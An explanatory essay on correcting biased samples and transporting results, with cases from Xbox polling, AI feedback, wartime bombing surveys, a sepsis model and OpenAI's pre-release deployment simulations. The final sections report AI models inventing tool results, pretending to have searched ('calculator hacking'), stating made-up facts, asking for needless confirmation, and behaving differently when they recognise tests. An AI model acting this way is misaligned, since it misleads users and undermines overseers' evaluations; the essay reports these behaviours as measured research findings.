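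The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008. This produced 176,256 strata, with an average of about two respondents in each. Their regressions estimated a separate effect for each category, such as being over 65 or living in Ohio, and added the effects together. The estimate for older women in Ohio could therefore draw on data from older men, younger women and people in other states.

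The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The average error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points, and the median was 1.8. The estimate for women aged 65 and over, a group unlikely to be reached through a games console, was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll (a survey of people leaving polling stations).

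This is good evidence that the method can correct a badly skewed sample, although the conditions were favourable. Respondents had reported their party and their previous vote, which predict a vote far better than the type of task predicts whether an AI answer will fail. Some errors also cancelled out in the national figure. Wang and colleagues overestimated Obama's support among white moderates by about 7 points compared with the exit poll, and underestimated it among conservative men by about 2. They published the analysis after the election, but took the target shares from the 2008 exit polls so that a forecaster could in principle have done the same beforehand.

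Those exit polls had 101,638 respondents, fewer than the number of strata, so at least 42% of the strata had no exit-poll voter. The target shares were therefore rough too. This roughness matters less for a national average than for a small group such as liberal Republicans, where the largest differences occurred.

The choice of attributes also affects apparent trends. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for demographics and then for party as well. They concluded that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates, with little real change of opinion. However, Wang and colleagues also adjusted for party, and their estimates still showed Obama's support falling after the first debate.

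An evaluator can test such a model by hiding the results of some well-sampled strata and predicting them from the rest. If the errors are large, or if a reasonable change to the regression moves the overall estimate a lot, the model's predictions for sparse strata may be unreliable. But even an excellent regression only predicts how the kind of people who were sampled would answer. If the women who used an Xbox voted differently from other women of the same age, party, state and so on, the model's estimates for women would be biased toward the Xbox users.

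### Users who press the feedback buttons

Many AI products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Few users press them, and those who do are more likely to be annoyed or delighted than the rest. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a way to estimate from these clicks what share of answers users as a whole would find satisfactory. The paper cites a deployed system whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, while the "recovered true quality" was 83%.

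These figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. Morandi co-wrote both papers. The earlier one is a defensive publication, which inventors release so that nobody else can patent their idea. Its abstract describes a system for correcting feedback and contains no figures. According to the later paper, the earlier one had no public, reproducible validation.

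The word "recovered" also suggests that the 83% came from a correction rather than from grading a random sample of answers. The 2026 paper tests the core method of the 2025 publication on simulated feedback and finds an error of 26 percentage points, which is a reason to doubt a figure produced this way. The 83% therefore needs independent confirmation, though the error doesn't show that it is too high, because the method underestimated quality in that simulation.

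A gap this large is arithmetically possible. The odds of a good answer would be 0.52 in the feedback and 4.9 among all answers, so a dissatisfied user would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to press a button as a satisfied one. Morandi and Viswanathan consider ratios between 1.5 and 6 typical. Differences in response rates between topics could account for the rest, but the 34% and 83% figures remain an unverified example.

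Their own test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from other models. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. Software grouped the prompts by meaning into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the 49% of answers left without a topic. Of the remaining 10,232 answers, 62.5% were satisfactory. The researchers then simulated feedback on these answers, with response rates that varied by topic and were higher for unsatisfactory answers.

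The table shows the error in percentage points. The ratio is the upper limit on how many times more likely a bad answer is to get feedback than a good one.

| Largest ratio | Average of the feedback | Sampling-probability weights by topic | Model with assumptions about response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

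Weighting by topic was almost exact when users responded to good and bad answers at the same rate, and it failed when they didn't. (The paper's abstract puts the smallest error of the plain average at 25 points, but its table of results has 2.5.)

The feedback counts alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Suppose a topic has 1,000 conversations, with 30 thumbs up and 70 thumbs down. All three explanations in the next table fit these counts exactly.

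| Satisfactory answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 14% |
| 75% | 4% | 28% |

Morandi and Viswanathan choose among such explanations by adding assumptions about how users respond. In their preferred model, they assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around both figures. Because these assumptions don't directly concern quality, the method is more defensible than assuming that the product is good.

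The simulation favored these assumptions, however. The response rate to good answers varied evenly between 2% and 12%, so it averaged 7%, as the model assumed. The researchers confirm that they set this value using the simulator. An operator of a real product would have to estimate it from click counts, and the researchers' shortcut for doing so treats about half of all answers as good. They show that the shortcut works tolerably if the true share of good answers is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than reasonable for a commercial product, but their own example of 83% is outside that range.

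The shortcut can be very inaccurate for a good product. Suppose 5% of conversations get a thumbs up and 10% a thumbs down. The shortcut implies that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If 83% of the answers were good, dissatisfied users would be almost ten times as likely to respond.

With a largest ratio of 10, the preferred model gave an estimated quality of 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. In 50 repetitions with different random feedback, the intervals always contained the true value, which is reassuring but partly reflects their width. The simulation used about 1,700 clicks, yet grading about 30 randomly chosen answers would give an interval about as wide. A company that can have 200 random answers graded would get a margin of about 7 points either way and would not need the assumptions. The feedback would still help it find topics where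 something has gone wrong.

### Reweighting by difficulty in persona tests

Post-stratification is more reliable when the missing cases come from a known list. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's score depends on how a question is written. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, such as an elderly library volunteer. A model then checked whether each rewrite still contained the answer, and they dropped the ones that failed.

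Easy questions may survive this check more often than hard ones, and that alone could raise a score. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly, for an average of 65%. If 90% of the easy questions but only half of the hard ones survive the check for one persona, the model will score 72% on the remaining questions, even though the persona's style made no difference.

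The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average score of ten models on its original wording. They sorted the questions into ten strata by this average and weighted the surviving questions to restore each stratum's share of the original benchmark. In the invented example, that would bring 72% back to 65%. Difficulty is a good attribute to weight by because it should be closely related to both whether a question survives and how models score on it. The researchers also know exactly how difficulty is distributed in the full benchmark, while an evaluator of live traffic seldom knows the full distribution of the attribute they weight by.

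Reweighting works only if the questions left in a stratum resemble the ones the check removed. They may not, since the check probably removed the most garbled versions. When Truong and colleagues added back some of the questions on which two checking models disagreed, the results got worse about 88% of the time, so they regard the measured drop in performance as conservative. That seems reasonable, although some of the restored questions may have been impossible to answer.

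The target population here is the original benchmark, so the correction makes the personas comparable but does not make the benchmark resemble real use. Truong and colleagues say the personas are not meant to represent how any group of people writes.

### When correct weights make the estimate worse

Suppose the developer took most of the test's information questions from complaints about earlier versions, so they are harder than usual. The assistant fails 10% of them but only 3% of the information questions that users ask. If the coding and writing cases are typical, the true failure rate for the covered traffic is 0.222 × 2% + 0.333 × 5% + 0.444 × 3%, or 3.4%.

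The unweighted rate is also 3.4%, but only by coincidence. The test had too few information questions and too many coding tasks, which lowered the rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the hard information questions raised it by the same amount.

| | Error from the mix of tasks | Error from the hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted rate, 3.4% | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Weighted rate, 6.6% | 0.0 | +3.1 | +3.1 |

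The weights are correct because they match the traffic shares exactly. They remove the error in the mix but raise the influence of the unusual questions from 10% to 44%, which increases the second error by the same factor. The weighted rate is 3.1 points too high, and its 95% interval, which starts at 3.7%, excludes the true value. In this example, weighting increases the error whenever fewer than about 6.5% of users' information questions fail.

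*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of survey respondents, makes the same distinction. Reweighting corrects for differences in recorded attributes where the source and target populations overlap, but the result is still biased if people with the same attributes respond differently in the two populations. Prediction-powered inference, which supplements human answers with machine predictions, can correct this bias, but its proofs assume that the attributes have the same distribution in both populations.

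Dividing the strata more finely sometimes reveals the fault. If the developer splits information questions by length and the weighted estimate drops sharply, the original strata were probably too coarse. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a similar check for their topics, and accept that a stable estimate does not prove the strata are good enough. Finer strata would not help if the hard questions looked like ordinary ones in every recorded attribute. The developer could still find the problem by grading 100 information questions drawn at random from an earlier version's logs. If that version fails at about the same rate, about three of the 100 answers would be wrong instead of ten.

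## Applying a finding to places that were not sampled

Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum with no cases, such as the invented assistant's tool-using tasks, because there are no results to count more heavily. Any estimate for these tasks must come from other kinds of tasks. Applying a result measured in one population to another is called *transport*. A developer who quotes 6.6% as the failure rate for all traffic is transporting that result to the tool-using tasks, perhaps without realizing it.

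### What transport assumes

The crudest form of transport assumes that the new group behaves exactly like the sampled ones. A more careful form first adjusts for known differences. Suppose 20% of the covered requests need several steps and fail 13% of the time, while the other 80% fail 5% of the time, which gives the same average of 6.6%. If 90% of tool-using tasks need several steps, the developer can combine their mix with the rates measured elsewhere:

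predicted failure rate = 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 5% = 12.2%

This works only if the sample contains some cases of every kind that occurs in the new group, which the developer can check. Requests of the same kind must also fail equally often in both groups, which the developer cannot check without grading some tool-using tasks. An assistant that books a meeting can fail in ways that a writing task cannot, for instance by choosing the wrong day in the calendar or giving up when a web page fails to load. If such faults add 15 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, the true rate is 27.2%.

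The developer can test the method on a group whose results are known. Coding tasks fail only 2% of the time, which is below the average failure rate for either kind of request. No mix of the two kinds could produce a rate that low, so step count does not explain the differences the developer has already measured. Using the number of steps to predict the failure rate of the one unmeasured group would therefore be rash.

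### The survey of Hull and Birmingham

British bombing policy in 1942 involved a much larger step of this kind. The Air Staff wanted to break the morale of German civilians, whom nobody in Britain could interview. Researchers could instead study people in the British towns that German aircraft had bombed heavily in 1940 and 1941.

*War on fear* (Burney, 2012) describes how Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who investigated air-raid injuries for the Ministry of Home Security, came to survey two of these towns. He first proposed studying how people behaved during raids, to help with shelter policy. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, wanted to know what bombing could do to Germany, and the project gradually shifted to that question. Zuckerman chose Hull and Birmingham because officials had an almost complete count of the bombs dropped there, and because he thought they could be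 treated as typical port and manufacturing towns.

The psychological work concentrated on Hull, where raids had damaged about half the housing. Between November 1941 and January 1942 the team interviewed a random sample of about 900 people, mainly dock workers. The Ministry of Home Security's *Tables of the psychological survey conducted in Hull in 1941* also have entries for housewives. Russell Fraser, the team's psychiatrist, asked people about physical symptoms and changes in sleep, drinking and smoking, rather than how frightened they had been. He looked for anxiety that persisted by day or seemed excessive at night.

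Random selection made the sample representative of the workers on the team's lists, but the lists probably missed some of the people who had coped worst. The raids Zuckerman chose to study took place in April, May and July, so a docker who had broken down or left town might no longer have been at work by the winter. Zuckerman had also promised that a properly run survey would not give the impression that raids naturally cause neurosis. He needed to reassure the Ministry of Pensions, which feared that research into neurosis would encourage claims for compensation.

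Zuckerman and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal completed the final report, the Ministry of Home Security's *Quantitative study of the total effect of air raids* (1942), on 8 April. According to Burney, they found "no evidence of breakdown of morale" at the intensity of bombing Birmingham and Hull had experienced. People felt alarm and anxiety during raids, but there was no panic and no measurable effect on health. Many people in Hull had left the city every night to sleep elsewhere. Newspapers and officials had taken this as a sign of collapse, but Zuckerman and Bernal considered it a reasonable response to the danger. A day earlier, their *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids on Birmingham and Hull* (1942) had put the deaths in Birmingham at 2,000, or 0.2% of the population, and described the interference with work and morale as low.

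Later research mostly supports them. Durodie, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably in Britain during the bombing. They leave open whether more people developed physical complaints without a clear physical cause, such as some kinds of indigestion. They also point out that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital, so admission figures could understate the distress.

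### Lord Cherwell's calculation

On 30 March 1942, before the final report was finished, Cherwell sent Churchill a minute (a short official memorandum) that used results from Birmingham, Hull and other British towns to predict the effect of bombing Germany. One ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each new bomber to drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and British factories to produce about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. He predicted that if half the bombs hit built-up areas, they would make most of the people in Germany's 58 largest towns homeless. These towns had 22 million inhabitants, about a third of the population.

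The totals follow from his figures. Ten thousand bombers carrying 40 tons each would drop 400,000 tons, and half of that would make between 20 and 40 million people homeless. But this assumes that no bomb falls on a house that an earlier one has destroyed. If the bombs were scattered at random over the towns, the expected number would be about 13 to 18 million, which is still a majority but a smaller one.

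Cherwell also wrote that people seemed to mind losing their home more than having friends or even relatives killed. He said that Hull had shown signs of strain although only a tenth of its houses were demolished, and that Bomber Command should be able to do ten times as much harm to each of the German towns. He wrote that there seemed "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

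Sir Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, went through the calculation in April and reached a much smaller total.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Total bombs dropped | 400,000 tons | about half as much |
| Share landing in built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Bombs on the towns | 200,000 tons | 50,000 tons at most |
| Effect compared with the raids on British towns | 10 times as great | 3 or 4 times as great |

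Tizard noticed that if bombers were lost after an average of 14 flights, as Cherwell's figures implied, Bomber Command would end the period no larger than it began. He also doubted that crews could find the towns at night under heavy fire, because the new navigation aid had a short range and the Germans would soon learn to jam it. He concluded that the bombing would do great damage but could not be decisive by the middle of 1943, and that Britain might lose the war in other ways while it tried. Patrick Blackett, the Navy's director of operational research, thought Cherwell had overestimated the possible results by 600%.

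Cherwell replied that he had used round numbers partly to save the Prime Minister the arithmetic, and that even Tizard's smaller tonnage would have catastrophic effects. Tizard had not denied this, but had argued that a catastrophe for the towns might not decide the war.

### Two separate faults

Cherwell's first mistake was in how he used the British evidence. The signs of strain he cited are consistent with the anxiety Zuckerman and Bernal reported, but he left out their main result, that morale had not broken down. He also assumed that harm to morale would grow in proportion to the number of houses destroyed. No British town had lost most of its houses, so even a perfect survey of Hull could not show what would happen to a British town after losses on that scale.

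Zuckerman later said that Cherwell's conclusion was the opposite of the survey's. That is fair about morale in Hull but less fair about the effect of heavier bombing. The final report ends with a guess that completely breaking down a town's life and work would take raids about five times as intense as any in Britain. Cherwell was predicting ten times as much harm, well above that level, while Tizard's estimate of three or four times would fall below it. But the guess had almost no basis. Burney found the same sentence in several earlier drafts with a blank where the number should be.

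The second fault was to assume that Germans would respond as the British had, or as Cherwell thought the British would under heavier attack. German towns had different buildings and defences, but the political differences probably mattered more. Dislike of their government might make Germans give up sooner than the British, but fear of its police might keep them from acting on their despair. Nobody in London had the evidence to say which effect would be stronger.

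Few of the people involved treated this as the main uncertainty. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, told Churchill that Cherwell's prediction would come true only if factories delivered the bombers, the bombers survived long enough, half the bombs hit their targets, and commanders did not divert aircraft to other work. None of these conditions concerned what Germans would do after being bombed.

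Cherwell still had a reasonable case for his approach. He could compare the weight of bombs with the damage and the inhabitants' reactions only for British towns, and without that evidence the government would have had to guess. He stated his assumption about accuracy, and he left out fires, damage to factories and the 6,000 heavy bombers the Americans planned to build, all of which would have increased the effect. Britain also had few other ways of attacking Germany directly in early 1942. A policy can be worth trying on weak evidence if the alternatives are poor, though Tizard and the Navy thought bombers could do more good against submarines and warships.

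A directive of 14 February had already made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target. His minute helped to protect that policy when Parliament and the Navy were questioning it. The government then asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, to assess what bombing could achieve. In May he reported that he could not tell whether the German raids had seriously affected morale even in Britain, so he had no baseline for judging the future bombing of Germany.

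Some evidence from Germany itself arrived that autumn. Eden (1942), in *The effects of air raids on German civilian morale*, concluded that the raids had weakened Germans' loyalty to their government only in the areas immediately affected. Morale had suffered, however, and the German authorities were worried about the coming winter. But the raids so far had been much lighter than those Cherwell had in mind.

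### Asking the Germans in 1945

Researchers could not question the people Cherwell had made predictions about until the war ended. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) draws mainly on interviews with a cross-section of 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945. The interviews took place in 34 towns, ranging from places that had escaped bombing to cities hit by almost 50,000 tons of bombs, so the survey's Morale Division could compare towns by how heavily they had been bombed. The division also analysed 2,200 captured letters and the morale reports that local agents had written for Nazi officials.

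Cherwell was partly right, because bombing had seriously depressed morale. Fear, hopelessness, distrust of leaders and willingness to surrender were more common among people who had experienced raids than among those who had not. People tended to be angry at the Nazi government for starting the air war and failing to stop the bombers, so the raids did not stiffen their resistance.

Cherwell was wrong to assume that morale would fall in proportion to the damage. In Germany, the largest difference in morale was between towns that had not been bombed and those that had been bombed lightly. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of the same size that had received far fewer bombs, and it was as poor in towns that had lost a moderate share of their homes as in those that had lost a large share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a tenth of a town's houses lowers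 an index of morale from 100 to 90. By Cherwell's reasoning, losing all of them would lower it to zero, but with a response like the one in Germany, it might fall only to 88.

Low morale also had less effect on the war than he expected. German workers' output fell somewhat, but habit, propaganda and terror kept most of them at their jobs. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one in every 1,200 adults for a political or religious offence. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, poor morale did not seriously endanger the war effort until the last months of 1944 and early 1945, when Germany was losing territory and its economy was in chaos. The survey ranks bombing below other military developments as a cause of defeatism.

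This did not strictly test Cherwell's prediction for the whole country, because the destruction never reached the level he described. The survey estimates that bombing destroyed or irreparably damaged about 1.9 million homes over the whole war. At five people to a home, the ratio implied by Cherwell's figures, about nine million people lost their homes, whereas he expected the "great majority" of 22 million to lose theirs by mid-1943. Some cities suffered much heavier damage than the average, but their inhabitants did not stop working for the war either.

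Three-quarters of Germans were said to have regarded the war as lost by the start of 1944, but people were asked after the defeat, and many may have remembered their doubts as earlier and stronger than they were. They were also talking to representatives of the countries occupying their own, and had good reason to play down any faith they had once had in victory. The comparison between towns is safer if these effects were about equally strong everywhere. The wartime letters and official reports also help, because their writers did not know how the war would end.

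Migration is a more serious problem for the comparison. According to the survey, people with poorer morale tended to leave the heavily bombed cities after the first raids. Those who remained would have been more resilient than the original population, so the effect of heavy bombing would look smaller than it was. The survey gives this as one reason morale did not drop further, along with apathy that made exhausted people easier for the regime to control. Nobody can say how much each contributed without following individuals from before the raids.

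The survey's advice about bombing also went beyond its sample. Its Morale Division concluded that lighter raids spread over as many places as possible would have done the most harm to morale for a given weight of bombs. But people in the lightly bombed towns had heard what was happening to the large cities. In August 1943 a German official in Würzburg reported that evacuees from Hamburg were talking of half a million dead, more than the survey's estimate for all of Germany for the whole war. Light raids might have been less frightening if no city had been bombed heavily.

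The interviewers also could not work in the Soviet zone, which contained heavily bombed cities such as Dresden and Magdeburg. But the survey's national estimates of 305,000 civilians killed and 780,000 wounded include that zone, so the Morale Division had to assume that the interviews in the West represented the East as well. This is a much smaller extrapolation than from Hull to Hamburg, since people in both parts of Germany had lived under the same government and the same bombing campaign.

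The survey also argues that the Allies could have learned much of this in time to use it. Pilot studies with captured letters, prisoners of war and foreign workers had shown that researchers could measure the effects of different kinds of bombing during the war. Those sources were badly skewed, as the prisoner polls were, but they drew on Germans or other people who had been bombed in Germany. Even a small and biased sample from the target population can show that a result from elsewhere does not hold there.

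### A sepsis model in new hospitals

In a more recent case, from medical AI, researchers did test the new population. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan. At the alert level the hospital used, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

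The difference may not be due entirely to the hospital, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Their result also came from only one institution, so it could not show how well the model worked elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later tested the model in nine hospitals belonging to one network and found scores from 0.55 to 0.73, so one hospital's result could not safely be applied to another, even under the same management.

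Another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests one reason. The model did little better than guessing when the researchers counted only the scores it gave before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It seems to have relied partly on evidence of that suspicion, such as the tests doctors ordered. Such a model will work differently wherever doctors order tests at different times, even if the patients are the same. These studies concern an early version of one product and do not show how current medical AI performs.

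### Putting limits on the missing group

An evaluator who cannot sample a group and does not trust transport can still work out how much the group could change the total. In the running example, the covered tasks contribute 0.9 × 6.56%, or 5.9 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If t is the failure rate of tool-using tasks,

overall failure rate = 5.9% + 0.1 × t

Since t must lie between 0% and 100%, the overall rate lies between 5.9% and 15.9%. The range is ten points wide because the missing tasks are 10% of the traffic. The same arithmetic gives a range of 80 points for Bartov's German army, because the missing Eastern Front had a weight of 80%. Bounds like these are useful only when the missing share is small.

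Extra assumptions narrow the range. If tool-using tasks fail at most 30% of the time, the overall failure rate is at most 8.9%. If they also fail at least as often as information questions, the overall rate is at least 6.9%. The developer needs a reason for each limit, such as results from an earlier version of the assistant. High coding scores would be a poor reason to set a low upper limit, because METR found that AI systems in early 2025 could handle only far shorter tasks when they had to operate a computer through its screen.

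These limits hold only if the 6.6% is exact. Its 95% interval is 3.7% to 9.4%, which contributes between 3.4 and 8.4 points to the overall rate. Adding the uncertainty from the missing tasks, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 18.4%, or up to 11.4% with the 30% ceiling. Grading more coding, writing and information cases would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the ten points from the missing tasks.

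The developer can also work backward from a decision and calculate how often the missing group would have to fail to change it. If the developer will delay the release when more than 10% of all conversations fail, and takes the 5.9 points as given, tool-using tasks would have to fail more than 41% of the time to cause a delay. People who know the assistant can debate whether that failure rate is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on a single estimate.

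The same approach works for choosing between Model A and Model B. On the covered tasks, A adds 7.2 points to the overall failure rate and B adds 5.9. A is therefore better overall only if its failure rate on tool-using tasks is more than 13 points below B's. A difference that large may be unlikely if the two models use the same software to operate a browser and calendar. But if A's developer has trained it specially for tool-using tasks, the missing tasks could easily determine which model is better overall.

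Bounds can also show how much a published national figure depends on places nobody visited. Suppose the Soviet zone held a quarter of the German population, and three-quarters of the people in the other zones had regarded the war as lost by early 1944. The share for the whole country would then be between 56% and 81%. The claim that most Germans regarded the war as lost would therefore hold whatever people in the Soviet zone thought, provided that the interviewees in the other zones remembered correctly.

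A limit on the average failure rate does not limit the rate within the missing group. If the estimate for the covered cases is right, the assistant's overall failure rate cannot exceed 15.9%, but it could still fail every time for a customer who wants it only to manage a calendar.

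## Sampling live AI traffic and checking the forecast

The estimated failure rate for the invented assistant ranged from 3.4% to 18.4%, mainly because nobody had graded a tool-using task. If an earlier version already handled such tasks, 1,000 requests drawn at random from its logs would include about 100 of them. If 27% of those tasks failed, bringing the overall failure rate to 8.6%, the sample's margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way.

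However, the logs contain the old version's answers, and the developer wants to know how the new version will do. One solution is to give the old requests to the new version. OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

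1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader and measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
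5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the post-release rates.

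The table gives six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies. Three were very good and three were poor.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
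| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as though it had searched. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

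Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so half of the forecasts were within that factor of the measured rate, and the others were generally within a factor of two to five. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the measured rates too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

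### Predicting a rise or a fall

For nine of the categories, OpenAI already had a test built from *challenging prompts*, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

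Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they could not predict a rise or a fall. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective forecasts. In the other four, from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the challenging prompts twice.

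The challenging prompts were even less useful for predicting exact rates. They overrepresent difficult requests, but nobody knows how likely each request was to be included, so an evaluator cannot reweight the results to match ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues instead fitted a curve for each category that related the test scores of three earlier models to their real rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, because GPT-5.4 had failed none of the prompts. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories.

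### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would predict better than this, but their results for GPT-5.4 do not support it. The simulated rate scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The score depends on how probable each forecast made the counts the researchers later observed, and common behaviours affect it most. The simulation gained a lot on false claims about tools and lost about as much on made-up facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss, but the simulation would have come out slightly behind even without it.

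OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did. Developers most need warning of such changes, but this comparison chooses categories by their outcome, so the previous rate must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one. Nobody knows before release which categories these will be.

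A developer could instead look at the changes the simulation predicts. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in only four of them. One reason is that the simulation is biased, so a simulated rate can differ from a real one even if the model's behaviour has not changed. Running both the old and the new model through the simulation should cancel much of this bias. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of each change this way, which may be why those predictions did better.

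The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. In the table, a small p-value means chance alone would rarely favour the simulation so strongly.

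| Forecasts | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected rival forecasts | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts the team made entirely before release passed neither test at the usual 0.05 significance level. The final figures narrowly passed the test against challenging prompts. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, which lets readers see how much the result depended on the version.

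### Changed traffic or an unrealistic test

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. This gave them three rates for each category: F, the forecast from the old traffic; S, the simulated rate on the new traffic; and A, the actual rate after release. The error of the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

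F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

The first ratio compares two simulations of the same model, so it measures the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares a simulation with reality on the same traffic, so it measures how realistic the simulation is. Suppose the rates are 10, 20 and 16 per 100,000. The change in traffic makes the forecast too low by a factor of two, while the unrealistic simulation makes it too high by a factor of 1.25. The errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 1.6.

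The unrealistic simulation was the larger source of error in the worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking. The largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had been perfectly realistic. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that handled simulated requests differently from real ones, and they say they have since fixed this.

This result is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot control what users will ask. However, it comes from two similar models released a few months apart. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that the old logs do not contain, and the researchers warn against assuming the method would work in that case.

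Traffic also changes between releases. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product. Even so, it suggests drawing the old conversations from the last few weeks before a release, rather than from the longer periods the study used.

Another advantage of real requests is that models have difficulty distinguishing them from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the cases in every conventional evaluation as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

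### Simulating the tools

Tool-using tasks are harder to replay than ordinary chats. An AI agent may read files, send messages and change a database, and its next step depends on the results. The developer cannot safely let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, and the files may have changed since the original conversation.

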